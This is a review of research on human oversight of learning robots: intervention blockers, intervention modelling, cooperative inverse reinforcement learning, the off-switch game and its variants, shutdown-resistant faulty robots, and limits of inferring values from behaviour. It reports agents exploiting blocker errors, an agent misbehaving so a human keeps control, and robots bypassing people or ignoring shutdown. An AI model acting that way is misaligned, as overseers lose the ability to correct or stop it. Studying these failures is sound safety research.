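If a robot frightens a person at a counter by approaching fast, she can press a stop button even when nobody has written a safety constraint that covers her fear. Engineers can use a model of when she would press it in two ways. They can train a program to block dangerous actions when she isn't watching, or they can build a robot that treats a stop as evidence about what she wants and uses that evidence to decide whether to obey.

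### Training a program to block what she would block

A person can't watch a learning robot for millions of steps. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watches only the first few hours. She sees each action $a$ that the learning agent proposes in state $s$. If she finds it unacceptable, she sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to predict from $s$ and $a$ whether she would have stepped in. Once it predicts well on decisions held back from training, it takes over from her.

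Let $b(s,a) = 1$ when the Blocker stops an action and 0 otherwise. The agent then faces a changed transition function:

$$T_b(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } b(s,a) = 0, \\ T(s' \mid s, a^*) & \text{if } b(s,a) = 1. \end{cases}$$

The policy can propose any action, but only actions the Blocker allows reach the environment. The human model therefore constrains each individual action, which is stricter than limiting average cost. It also keeps working while the policy is untrained or getting worse.

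Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, each with one outcome defined as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment, so she needed no skill at the games. After about 4.5 hours of human oversight, the Blocker took over. In Pong and Space Invaders it stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

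Penalties without blocking worked less well. Even when the penalties were large, agents that could still cause catastrophes never completely stopped causing them. After an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning, the agent attempted far fewer catastrophes. They concluded that once the agent stopped having bad experiences, further training made it forget what it had learned from them. A penalty in the objective may therefore remain effective only if accidents occasionally happen.

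### How policy search finds the Blocker's mistakes

Road Runner was harder because an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

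The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight but still means a death every 10,000 frames on average. If one of the Blocker's errors leads to reward, policy search will make that rare error common, so accuracy on recorded decisions overstates how safe the Blocker is.

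Human labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the oversight time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. The ratio was that low only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes constantly. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. This is awkward for robots. A reckless one supplies examples quickly, but somebody has to catch every dangerous movement in time, while a careful one supplies hardly any.

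Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the labour with a learned model of the environment. Their agent first plans with this model, and data from that stage trains both the blocker and a conventional policy. They tested it in a small grid world where the agent has to cross an island without entering the water. After 1,000 labelled steps, their blocker matched the human's decisions 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on data from an agent that did not plan. The complete system entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for a conventional agent with its own blocker. Without any blocker, the planning agent entered the water 100 times and the conventional agent 188 times, so planning accounts for much of the difference.

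With 1,000 steps of training data, the planning agent's blocker caught every dangerous action in the test, yet the agent still entered the water 22 times. The test probably did not cover all the situations the agent reached later. A blocker that keeps learning might cope better. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy to decide when to step in, what corrective action to take and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a backup.

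### Using interventions to improve the policy

Interventions can also change what the robot tries to do. RLIF, a method summarised in *UniIntervene++*, gives the robot a negative reward when a person steps in. The robot learns to avoid whatever leads to interventions, even if the person's corrections are poor. This puts the human model in the objective, so the robot can raise its score by changing the person's behaviour instead of its own. For example, it might learn to move quickly when the person isn't looking.

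In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) ran into the opposite problem. In a preliminary experiment, they gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control, and it learned to misbehave all the time so that the person would keep control. Their final method uses no rewards. It assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent action it replaced, then spreads these values to earlier steps. In a driving simulator, people controlled 14,600 of about 40,000 training steps, and the trained agent reached its destination in 86% of test drives. Training still involved about 77 crashes despite human supervision.

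*MILE* models her decision itself. Let $\pi_h$ be the policy she would follow if she controlled the robot, and $\hat\pi_R$ the policy she expects the robot to follow. The probability that she intervenes is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi_R}\big[\log \pi_h(a \mid s) - \log \pi_h(a' \mid s)\big] - c\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and $c$ represents the effort of stepping in. The difference between the logarithms measures how much better her own action is than the one she expects. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, it equals the difference in value, so the method never has to learn a separate value function.

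Two neural networks represent $\pi_h$ and $\hat\pi_R$. Training fits both to when she stepped in, and also fits $\pi_h$ to what she did when she took control. The robot then uses $\pi_h$ as its own policy and discards the rest of the model, so nothing checks its actions after training.

The physical test of MILE used a WidowX robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole in a box. The arm's initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. In each round of training, a person supervised three attempts and took over when necessary. After four rounds with MILE, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula.

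A study with ten people is better evidence about the formula. They intervened 30–40% of the time, and MILE predicted their interventions better than both a conventional classifier and a rule that always predicted no intervention. All of these results measure how well the robot learned a task, not how much harm the interventions prevented.

### What silence means

In most of the recorded steps, nobody intervenes. Peng and colleagues treat these steps as consistent with what the person wants and acknowledge that this requires her to be available and attentive throughout training. Saunders and colleagues label every unblocked action as safe, so the Blocker learns to allow any unsafe action the overseer misses.

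In MILE's model, how much the robot can infer from a person's silence depends on $c$, the effort of stopping it. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person at the counter objecting to the short route. If she objects, her alternative is better by 1 than the action she expects from the robot, and if she doesn't, it is worse by 1. When stopping the robot takes no effort ($c = 0$), she stops it with probability 0.84 if she objects and 0.16 if she doesn't, so silence lowers the probability that she objects to 0.16. If the button is across the room ($c = 2$), she stops the robot with probability only 0.16 even when she objects, and silence lowers the probability that she objects only to 0.46.

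Engineers set $c$ by hand in MILE, so they can easily get it wrong. If the robot assumes $c = 0$ when the true value is 2, then after ten deliveries without an intervention it estimates the probability of an objection at less than one in ten million. The correct figure is about 0.15 if each delivery counts as independent evidence. But if the person doesn't know where the button is, ten deliveries without an intervention provide no more evidence than one.

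Besides wanting to save effort, she may say nothing because she expects the robot to slow down, and then find it rushing past her. MILE also notes that people sometimes wait to see whether the robot will make a recoverable mistake. Its model cannot represent this because it considers only the current state. MILE also assumes that people have an accurate idea of the robot's policy. Its participants saw three sample runs before the experiment, but a visitor to the kitchen would have no such preparation.

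### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

All of these methods assume that a stop takes effect. A more capable robot might be able to ignore the button or keep out of reach, and then its own objective has to give it a reason to accept correction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a framework for this, in which the person and the robot play a game and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants. She knows its value, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values. For example, if she wants coffee, the robot aims to help her get it and doesn't want coffee for itself.

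Because she and the robot share a reward, she gains by teaching it. In an example from the paper, she can make two office supplies, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she did that here, a robot that started with no idea of her preference would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, so it does not account for demonstrations chosen to teach the robot.

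Her actions may still leave the robot unsure of her reasons. Suppose she orders it to take the long route. If she dislikes being startled, only the long route is ideal, but if she is worried about a wet floor, the middle route would do equally well. Starting from even odds, the robot can raise the probability that she dislikes being startled only to two thirds, even if she never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this limit an inference ceiling and connects it to robots that fail to accept correction.

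The best strategies in cooperative IRL also assume that the person and the robot have coordinated perfectly in advance. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a related problem in which a person's choices carry information to the robot, and found that the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot interprets those choices by a different convention from the person's.

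### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use cooperative IRL to ask when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait. A faultless person lets it continue when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

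$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)].$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never smaller than either $U$ or 0, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and waiting for a faultless person is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If she makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, waiting is worth

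$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e,$$

so the robot should wait as long as $e$ is below 0.4. That is also the probability that acting would be a mistake. The robot defers if she is wrong less often than it would be.

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that $U$ is positive with probability 0.99. It values acting at 9.8 and waiting at $9.9 - 10e$, so it waits only if $e$ is below 0.01. If she actually errs 5% of the time, the robot acts without her and gets an average of 2, when waiting would have been worth 5.5. Misjudging how often she errs can also make the robot act when waiting would be better. If it has the right probability for $U$ but thinks she errs 45% of the time, it values waiting at 1.5, so it again acts and gets an average of 2.

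These results require the robot to treat her decision as evidence about $U$. If the robot only predicts that she will switch it off with a fixed probability $q$, waiting is worth $(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. This is never more than the better of its other two options, so the robot has no reason to preserve the switch. Estimating $q$ accurately doesn't help unless the robot also models how her decision depends on $U$.

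Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot continue and $C$ is the event that she overrules its best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on $U$. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her decisions were unrelated to $U$. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is small, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler's decisions carry little information. The researchers agree that such a car should not offer the child an off switch.

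A more uncertain robot defers more readily but is less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from, so designers cannot fix overconfidence by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The game also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot could learn about $U$ elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

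Later work relaxed the assumptions about how people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also study people with limited rationality, and show that an AI system must be uncertain about their preferences if it is not to disable its off switch. The example with $e$ above 0.4 shows that this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

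### When the robot knows something she doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may bypass the person even if she is perfectly rational and it knows her preferences exactly.

In their main example, an assistant has a program that will delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the assistant knows whether the program is of an old or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

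| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing whether the program is old or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects an average of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects +2. The overall average is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. Under the best policy, the assistant runs old programs immediately, bypassing her half the time, and waits only with modern ones. This raises the average to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$.

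If the assistant could tell her which type of program it has, she could make every decision herself, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without lowering the average payoff if she already has all of its relevant information or it can pass on everything it observes. But in some games, giving her more, but not all, of that information or letting the two exchange limited messages makes the assistant defer less often. So adding a small display of sensor readings to a kitchen robot would not necessarily make it wait for a person's decision more often.

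### When the robot's model of her values is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from a single stop to a series of orders. The robot infers the person's reward from her orders and may disobey when it estimates that another action would serve her better. If its model is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, this robot does better on average than one that follows every order, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

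The effect of a wrong model of the person depends on how the robot estimates her reward. Suppose the robot thinks she is twice as reliable as she is. A robot that picks the reward weights under which her orders are most probable will halve all the weights, which leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged. A robot that combines her orders with prior beliefs is more vulnerable, because her assumed reliability determines how much her orders count relative to those beliefs. With a correct model, using prior beliefs gives the best results, so designers may have to give up some performance to protect against this error.

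Errors about what the person cares about are worse. In simulations, a robot whose model left out relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed, while irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot begin by obeying every order and check whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the robot should go on obeying. A trial period of ten orders improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen long-run results when none were.

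In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that programming errors can defeat such safeguards. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. That lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the highest possible payoff of 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. The robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it doesn't account for the possibility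 of an error in its code.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about deference, which assume that the robot's beliefs follow correctly from a correct model. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases in which something has already gone wrong, and in those cases this assumption may have failed too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts that a system may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reaches the related conclusion that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences keeps taking suboptimal actions with some probability, however long it learns.

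Carey also shows how a robot could pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose and still be unsafe. Its software might record a better action and a worse one as the same action. The robot would then predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period but always carry out the worse action afterwards, so it would never shut down if that was the better action.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the off-switch game is a special case of this setup. The incentive to ask comes from the rewards the agent learns rather than from built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. Designers therefore don't need to specify that uncertainty correctly, but the approach depends on the learned rewards being right.

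Carey considers building the stop into the robot's control system, so that it takes effect whatever the robot calculates. In his example, the person can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown. She gets 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. In effect, this moves her stop from the objective to the constraints, where the sign error cannot affect it.

The faulty robot can still avoid the places where the button works, and it will if it expects to gain by doing so. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down for no reason. Designers could instead compensate the robot for shutting down with exactly the reward it would expect if it kept running. The robot would then let the person stop it unless it could gain even slightly more reward by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

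Carey would put the stop mechanism in a small module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward, prior beliefs or list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not provide a design.

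## What must hold for the model to reflect a person's values

Every method so far starts from something a person did, such as stepping back from the counter, choosing between two clips or pressing the stop button. An algorithm then finds the reward function that best explains that behaviour. Designers want the robot to serve what the person values on reflection, which may differ from both her behaviour and the inferred reward function. For example, a woman might step back each time the robot comes near, and a reward function that penalises close passes would explain this well. But on reflection she might say she would rather put up with the close passes, because the robot's detour makes a colleague who can't walk wait for his cup.

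Economists who infer "revealed preferences" from choices assume that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say this is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Asking people doesn't settle what they value either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Philosophers have proposed ways to reach a considered view, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and judgements until they agree. Armstrong and Mindermann regard all such proposals as underdefined and disputed.

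### From a percentage to a cost

Suppose engineers watch people in the kitchen and find that they choose to keep their distance from the robot 88% of the time. To add this preference to the designers' reward, the engineers have to convert the percentage into units of that reward. With two options, the Boltzmann rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{far})}{P(\text{close})} = e^{\beta d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\text{far})}{P(\text{close})},$$

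where $d$ is how much a close pass costs the person. The ratio is $0.88/0.12 \approx 7.3$, and its logarithm, the log-odds, is about 2. The data therefore determine only the product $\beta d$. To find $d$, the engineers have to assume a value for $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Cost of a close pass | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 | Short |
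| 0.67 | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 | Either |
| 0.4 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7 | Long |

Every row uses the same data, so the assumption determines which route the robot takes. More recordings of the same kind would make the percentage more precise but would provide no more information about $\beta$.

At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the better option. If $\beta$ is set low, the 12% of close passes count as carelessness by people who mind closeness a great deal, whereas if it is set high, they count as a sign that people mind only a little. Choosing $\beta$ is equivalent to choosing the weight $\lambda$ on the learned score. For example, a model fitted with $\beta = 1$ and weighted by $\lambda = 2.5$ produces the same robot behavior as one fitted with $\beta = 0.4$ and weighted by $\lambda = 1$.

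Designers can estimate $\beta$ from choices whose stakes they already know. For example, they could offer the same people two deliveries that differ by 3 units of task return because one arrives later. About 95% would choose the better delivery if $\beta$ were 1, and about 77% if it were 0.4. This test assumes that people value getting their cups on time as much as the designers do, and that they choose as carefully between delivery times as they do around a moving robot. Either assumption may be wrong, but both are easier to examine than a value of $\beta$ picked by convention.

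### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which errors in the behavioural model, the rule that links a person's reward to what she does, leave the learned reward usable. If people follow the Boltzmann rule, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the learned reward, as it did for the robot that learned from orders, so the ranking of policies stays correct. Skalse and Abate also proved that any other error in the rule will produce a wrong ranking for at least some reward functions.

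A wrong $\beta$ is therefore harmless when the learned reward is the robot's whole objective, but it matters for the kitchen robot, which adds the learned reward to a task reward that has its own units.

A less demanding standard requires the learned reward only to identify the policy that is best for her. It is met if she takes the best action more often than any other in every state, even if she is more careful at the counter than at the door. But a robot with its own task often can't follow the policy she would like best, and then it also needs a correct ranking of the other policies. Some algorithms assume that people always choose the best action. Skalse and Abate proved that these algorithms tolerate no error in that assumption under either standard.

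### When people are irrational in known ways

People also make systematic errors, such as planning too few steps ahead or overestimating their control over random events. No value of $\beta$ describes these errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, investigated how much such biases interfere with learning a reward. They used simulated people, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true reward. They produced each bias by changing one part of the equation that a perfect planner solves. They measured the robot's success by log loss, which is low when the robot gives the true reward a high probability.

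When the robot had the correct model of a bias, it often learned more from biased people than from rational ones. In small random decision problems, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had this effect, provided it had the right strength. In a driving task, a simulated driver with one of four rewards had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever reward they had, so the robot's log loss was 1.383, about what it would get by guessing among the four. With drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

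Errors are informative in the kitchen too. People who never made mistakes would keep their distance every time, whether the penalty for a close pass was 0.1 or 10. Only the 12% of passes that were close provide information about the size of the penalty.

The results were much worse when the robot wrongly assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann rule. Its conclusions could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a large one further away. A robot that applies the Boltzmann rule infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

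The model did not have to be exact. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. Using one model of short-sightedness in place of another also worked fairly well. But each simulated person had a single bias, and Chan and colleagues note that real people have a mixture of biases, including some not yet discovered.

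### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both reward and bias

Ideally, the robot would learn people's biases and rewards from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns her reward into a policy and includes all her biases. In their setup, the robot knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

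Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because for any $R$ there is a planner that turns it into $\pi$. If the woman at the counter always steps back from the robot, all of these explanations fit:

| Her planner | Her reward | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | She dislikes closeness | Keeping away |
| Chooses the worst action | She likes closeness | Coming close |
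| Ignores the reward | She wants nothing | Anything |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | She values doing exactly what she does | Anything, since she already does it |

Because they all predict the same behaviour, further observation cannot separate them.

Scientists usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and reward. In any reasonable programming language, the last two explanations are about as short as possible, because they add almost nothing to a description of the policy. The first two are nearly the same length as each other, since reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the robot little reason to choose her true reward over its exact opposite. The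 possible loss is large because, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results, but only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones at the bottom of the table. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so choosing one person's view adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

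A good objection to the conjecture is that the sensible explanation, even if very complicated, may still be the simplest one that produces her behaviour, which is also complicated. The shortest program for her policy might work by representing her actual desires and biases. The argument for the conjecture may also prove too much, because the history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions in equally strange ways, yet physicists use simplicity successfully. One answer is that any split that fits is enough to predict what happens, whereas a robot has to act on the reward half of the split. The objection also does little to rule out the reversed reward. Even if the true explanation is the shortest, it is only a few symbols shorter than its opposite, and the choice of programming language could cancel that advantage.

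Someone has to assume which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and conclude that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is irrational. Robots that learn from people also rely on such assumptions. The Boltzmann rule treats the most frequent choice as the best one, and DROPJ treats people's judgments that a clip is unsafe as correct.

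### Options the person did not have

The values a robot should infer from a person's choice depend on which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

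This kind of mistake can change the kitchen robot's route. Suppose the 88% comes from 100 recorded passes, 12 of them close, and that in 10 of the close ones people had no choice because stools blocked the rest of the room. In the other 90 passes, people kept their distance 88 times, which gives log-odds of 3.8 instead of 2. The short route is then worth only 6.2 even at $\beta = 1$, so the robot should take the long one.

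Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people who demonstrated paths across a grid containing lava. The robot had a wrong list of the paths each person was choosing from. In the median case, the wrong list did not make the robot's behaviour worse. They also proved that errors cancel out on average when the person would choose the same path from either list, and the robot is equally likely to have either list while the person has the other.

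The worst errors occurred when the best path was on the robot's list but not the person's, and she also had options the robot didn't know about. Regret could then be ten times the maximum for similar types of error. In the extreme case, the path she chose was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

An ordinary misunderstanding can cause a serious error. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people may take "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. She demonstrated a long path through some of the lava, and the robot's conclusions about her reward were so wrong that it lost 0.67 of return in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. When someone chooses an option that isn't on the robot's list of options, the robot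 can at least detect that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then switch to a safe default policy.

### Missing features and false beliefs

A learning algorithm can attribute a preference only to something the robot measures. If the robot was also moving fast during the close passes in the recordings, and the model includes distance but not speed, the algorithm will attribute people's dislike of speed to closeness. The robot will then avoid slow, close passes that nobody minds, and may drive too fast on the long route. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad policies.

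People's choices also depend on what they believe will happen. Suppose a woman lets the robot pass close to her because it saves her time worth 1 unit. She thinks the robot's arm touches people in 1% of close passes, but it actually touches them in 10%. If she chose rationally given her belief, she values avoiding a touch at less than 100 units. If the robot's model uses the true probability in place of her belief, it will put that value below 10 units, and the robot may take far too many risks with her.

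Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study false beliefs that come from limited attention. In their model, drivers plan as if the objects they ignore did not exist, so a driver who ignores ice has a false belief about how her car will move. In a simple grid world with two patches of ice, a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4, and hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100. A driver with no attention limits avoids both patches, one with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first, and one with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. A robot that assumed this last driver had noticed everything might conclude that she cared little about avoiding a crash.

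Banerjee and colleagues estimated these biases from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. Their estimates were more accurate for less consequential biases, such as ignoring traffic cones, than for dangerous ones, such as ignoring parked cars. In their model, drivers tend to notice whatever matters most for their plans, which partly hides a dangerous bias. To learn a driver's biases, the method also needs to know her reward, which ordinary IRL infers by making assumptions about her biases. The researchers later applied the method to real traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, but again estimated the biases of simulated drivers.

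Small errors about the person's beliefs can also matter. Skalse and Abate proved in a 2024 paper that the usual behavioural models don't guarantee that the learned reward will rank policies almost correctly, however small the error in the algorithm's assumptions about dynamics and discounting. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they had expected almost correct assumptions to be enough.

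### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Even if all these assumptions hold, several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well, which researchers call partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when two kinds of change can turn one into the other.

One of these, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average:

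$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big].$$

Suppose a close pass carries an average penalty of 2 for people, the figure for $\beta = 1$, and the robot's arm touches them in one close pass out of ten. They may dislike being touched, with a penalty of 20 per touch, or they may dislike closeness itself, with a penalty of 2 per close pass whether or not the arm touches them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour and give the short route a value of 8.

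Engineers then install a faster arm, which touches people in three close passes out of ten. If people dislike closeness, the short route is still worth 8, but if they dislike being touched, a close pass now subtracts 6 on average, so the short route is worth only 4 and the robot should take the long route. Engineers cannot tell from the old recordings which explanation is right.

The second kind of change is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

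$$\Delta R = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 at the counter and 0 elsewhere. A person receives an extra 9 when she arrives at the counter and loses 10 when she leaves one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is also worth 9, so the visit makes no difference to her. But if the robot used this reward with a discount factor of 0.8, the loss would be worth only 8. It would gain 1 from every brief visit and might keep returning to the counter for no reason.

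Neither change to the reward matters if the robot uses the learned reward with the same dynamics and discount factor as the people it learned from. Each change shifts the returns of all policies equally, if at all, so this holds even if the designers add a task reward. But a robot on wheels moves differently from a person on foot, and engineers often choose its discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in dynamics, two rewards that explain the behaviour equally well can differ as much as their measure of distance allows. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

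Engineers can reduce the ambiguity by observing people in several environments, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. In the kitchen, recordings with both arms would show whether people keep further away from the one that touches them more often. Designers can also exclude some reward functions in advance, for example by allowing penalties only for touching, but this helps only if they exclude the right ones. Asking people to compare clips is another way to separate the two explanations, because they can see whether the arm touched anyone in each one.

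### People who are still learning

People who have just met a robot may not yet know how they feel about it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out which actions are best for her, while an algorithm tries to infer her reward from her actions alone. At first they assume only that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero as she learns. The algorithm can then learn which action is best for her by predicting that she prefers whatever she did last time in the same state. But it may never learn how much better that action is, because for every algorithm there is some learner whose reward it keeps estimating wrongly, by a substantial amount on average.

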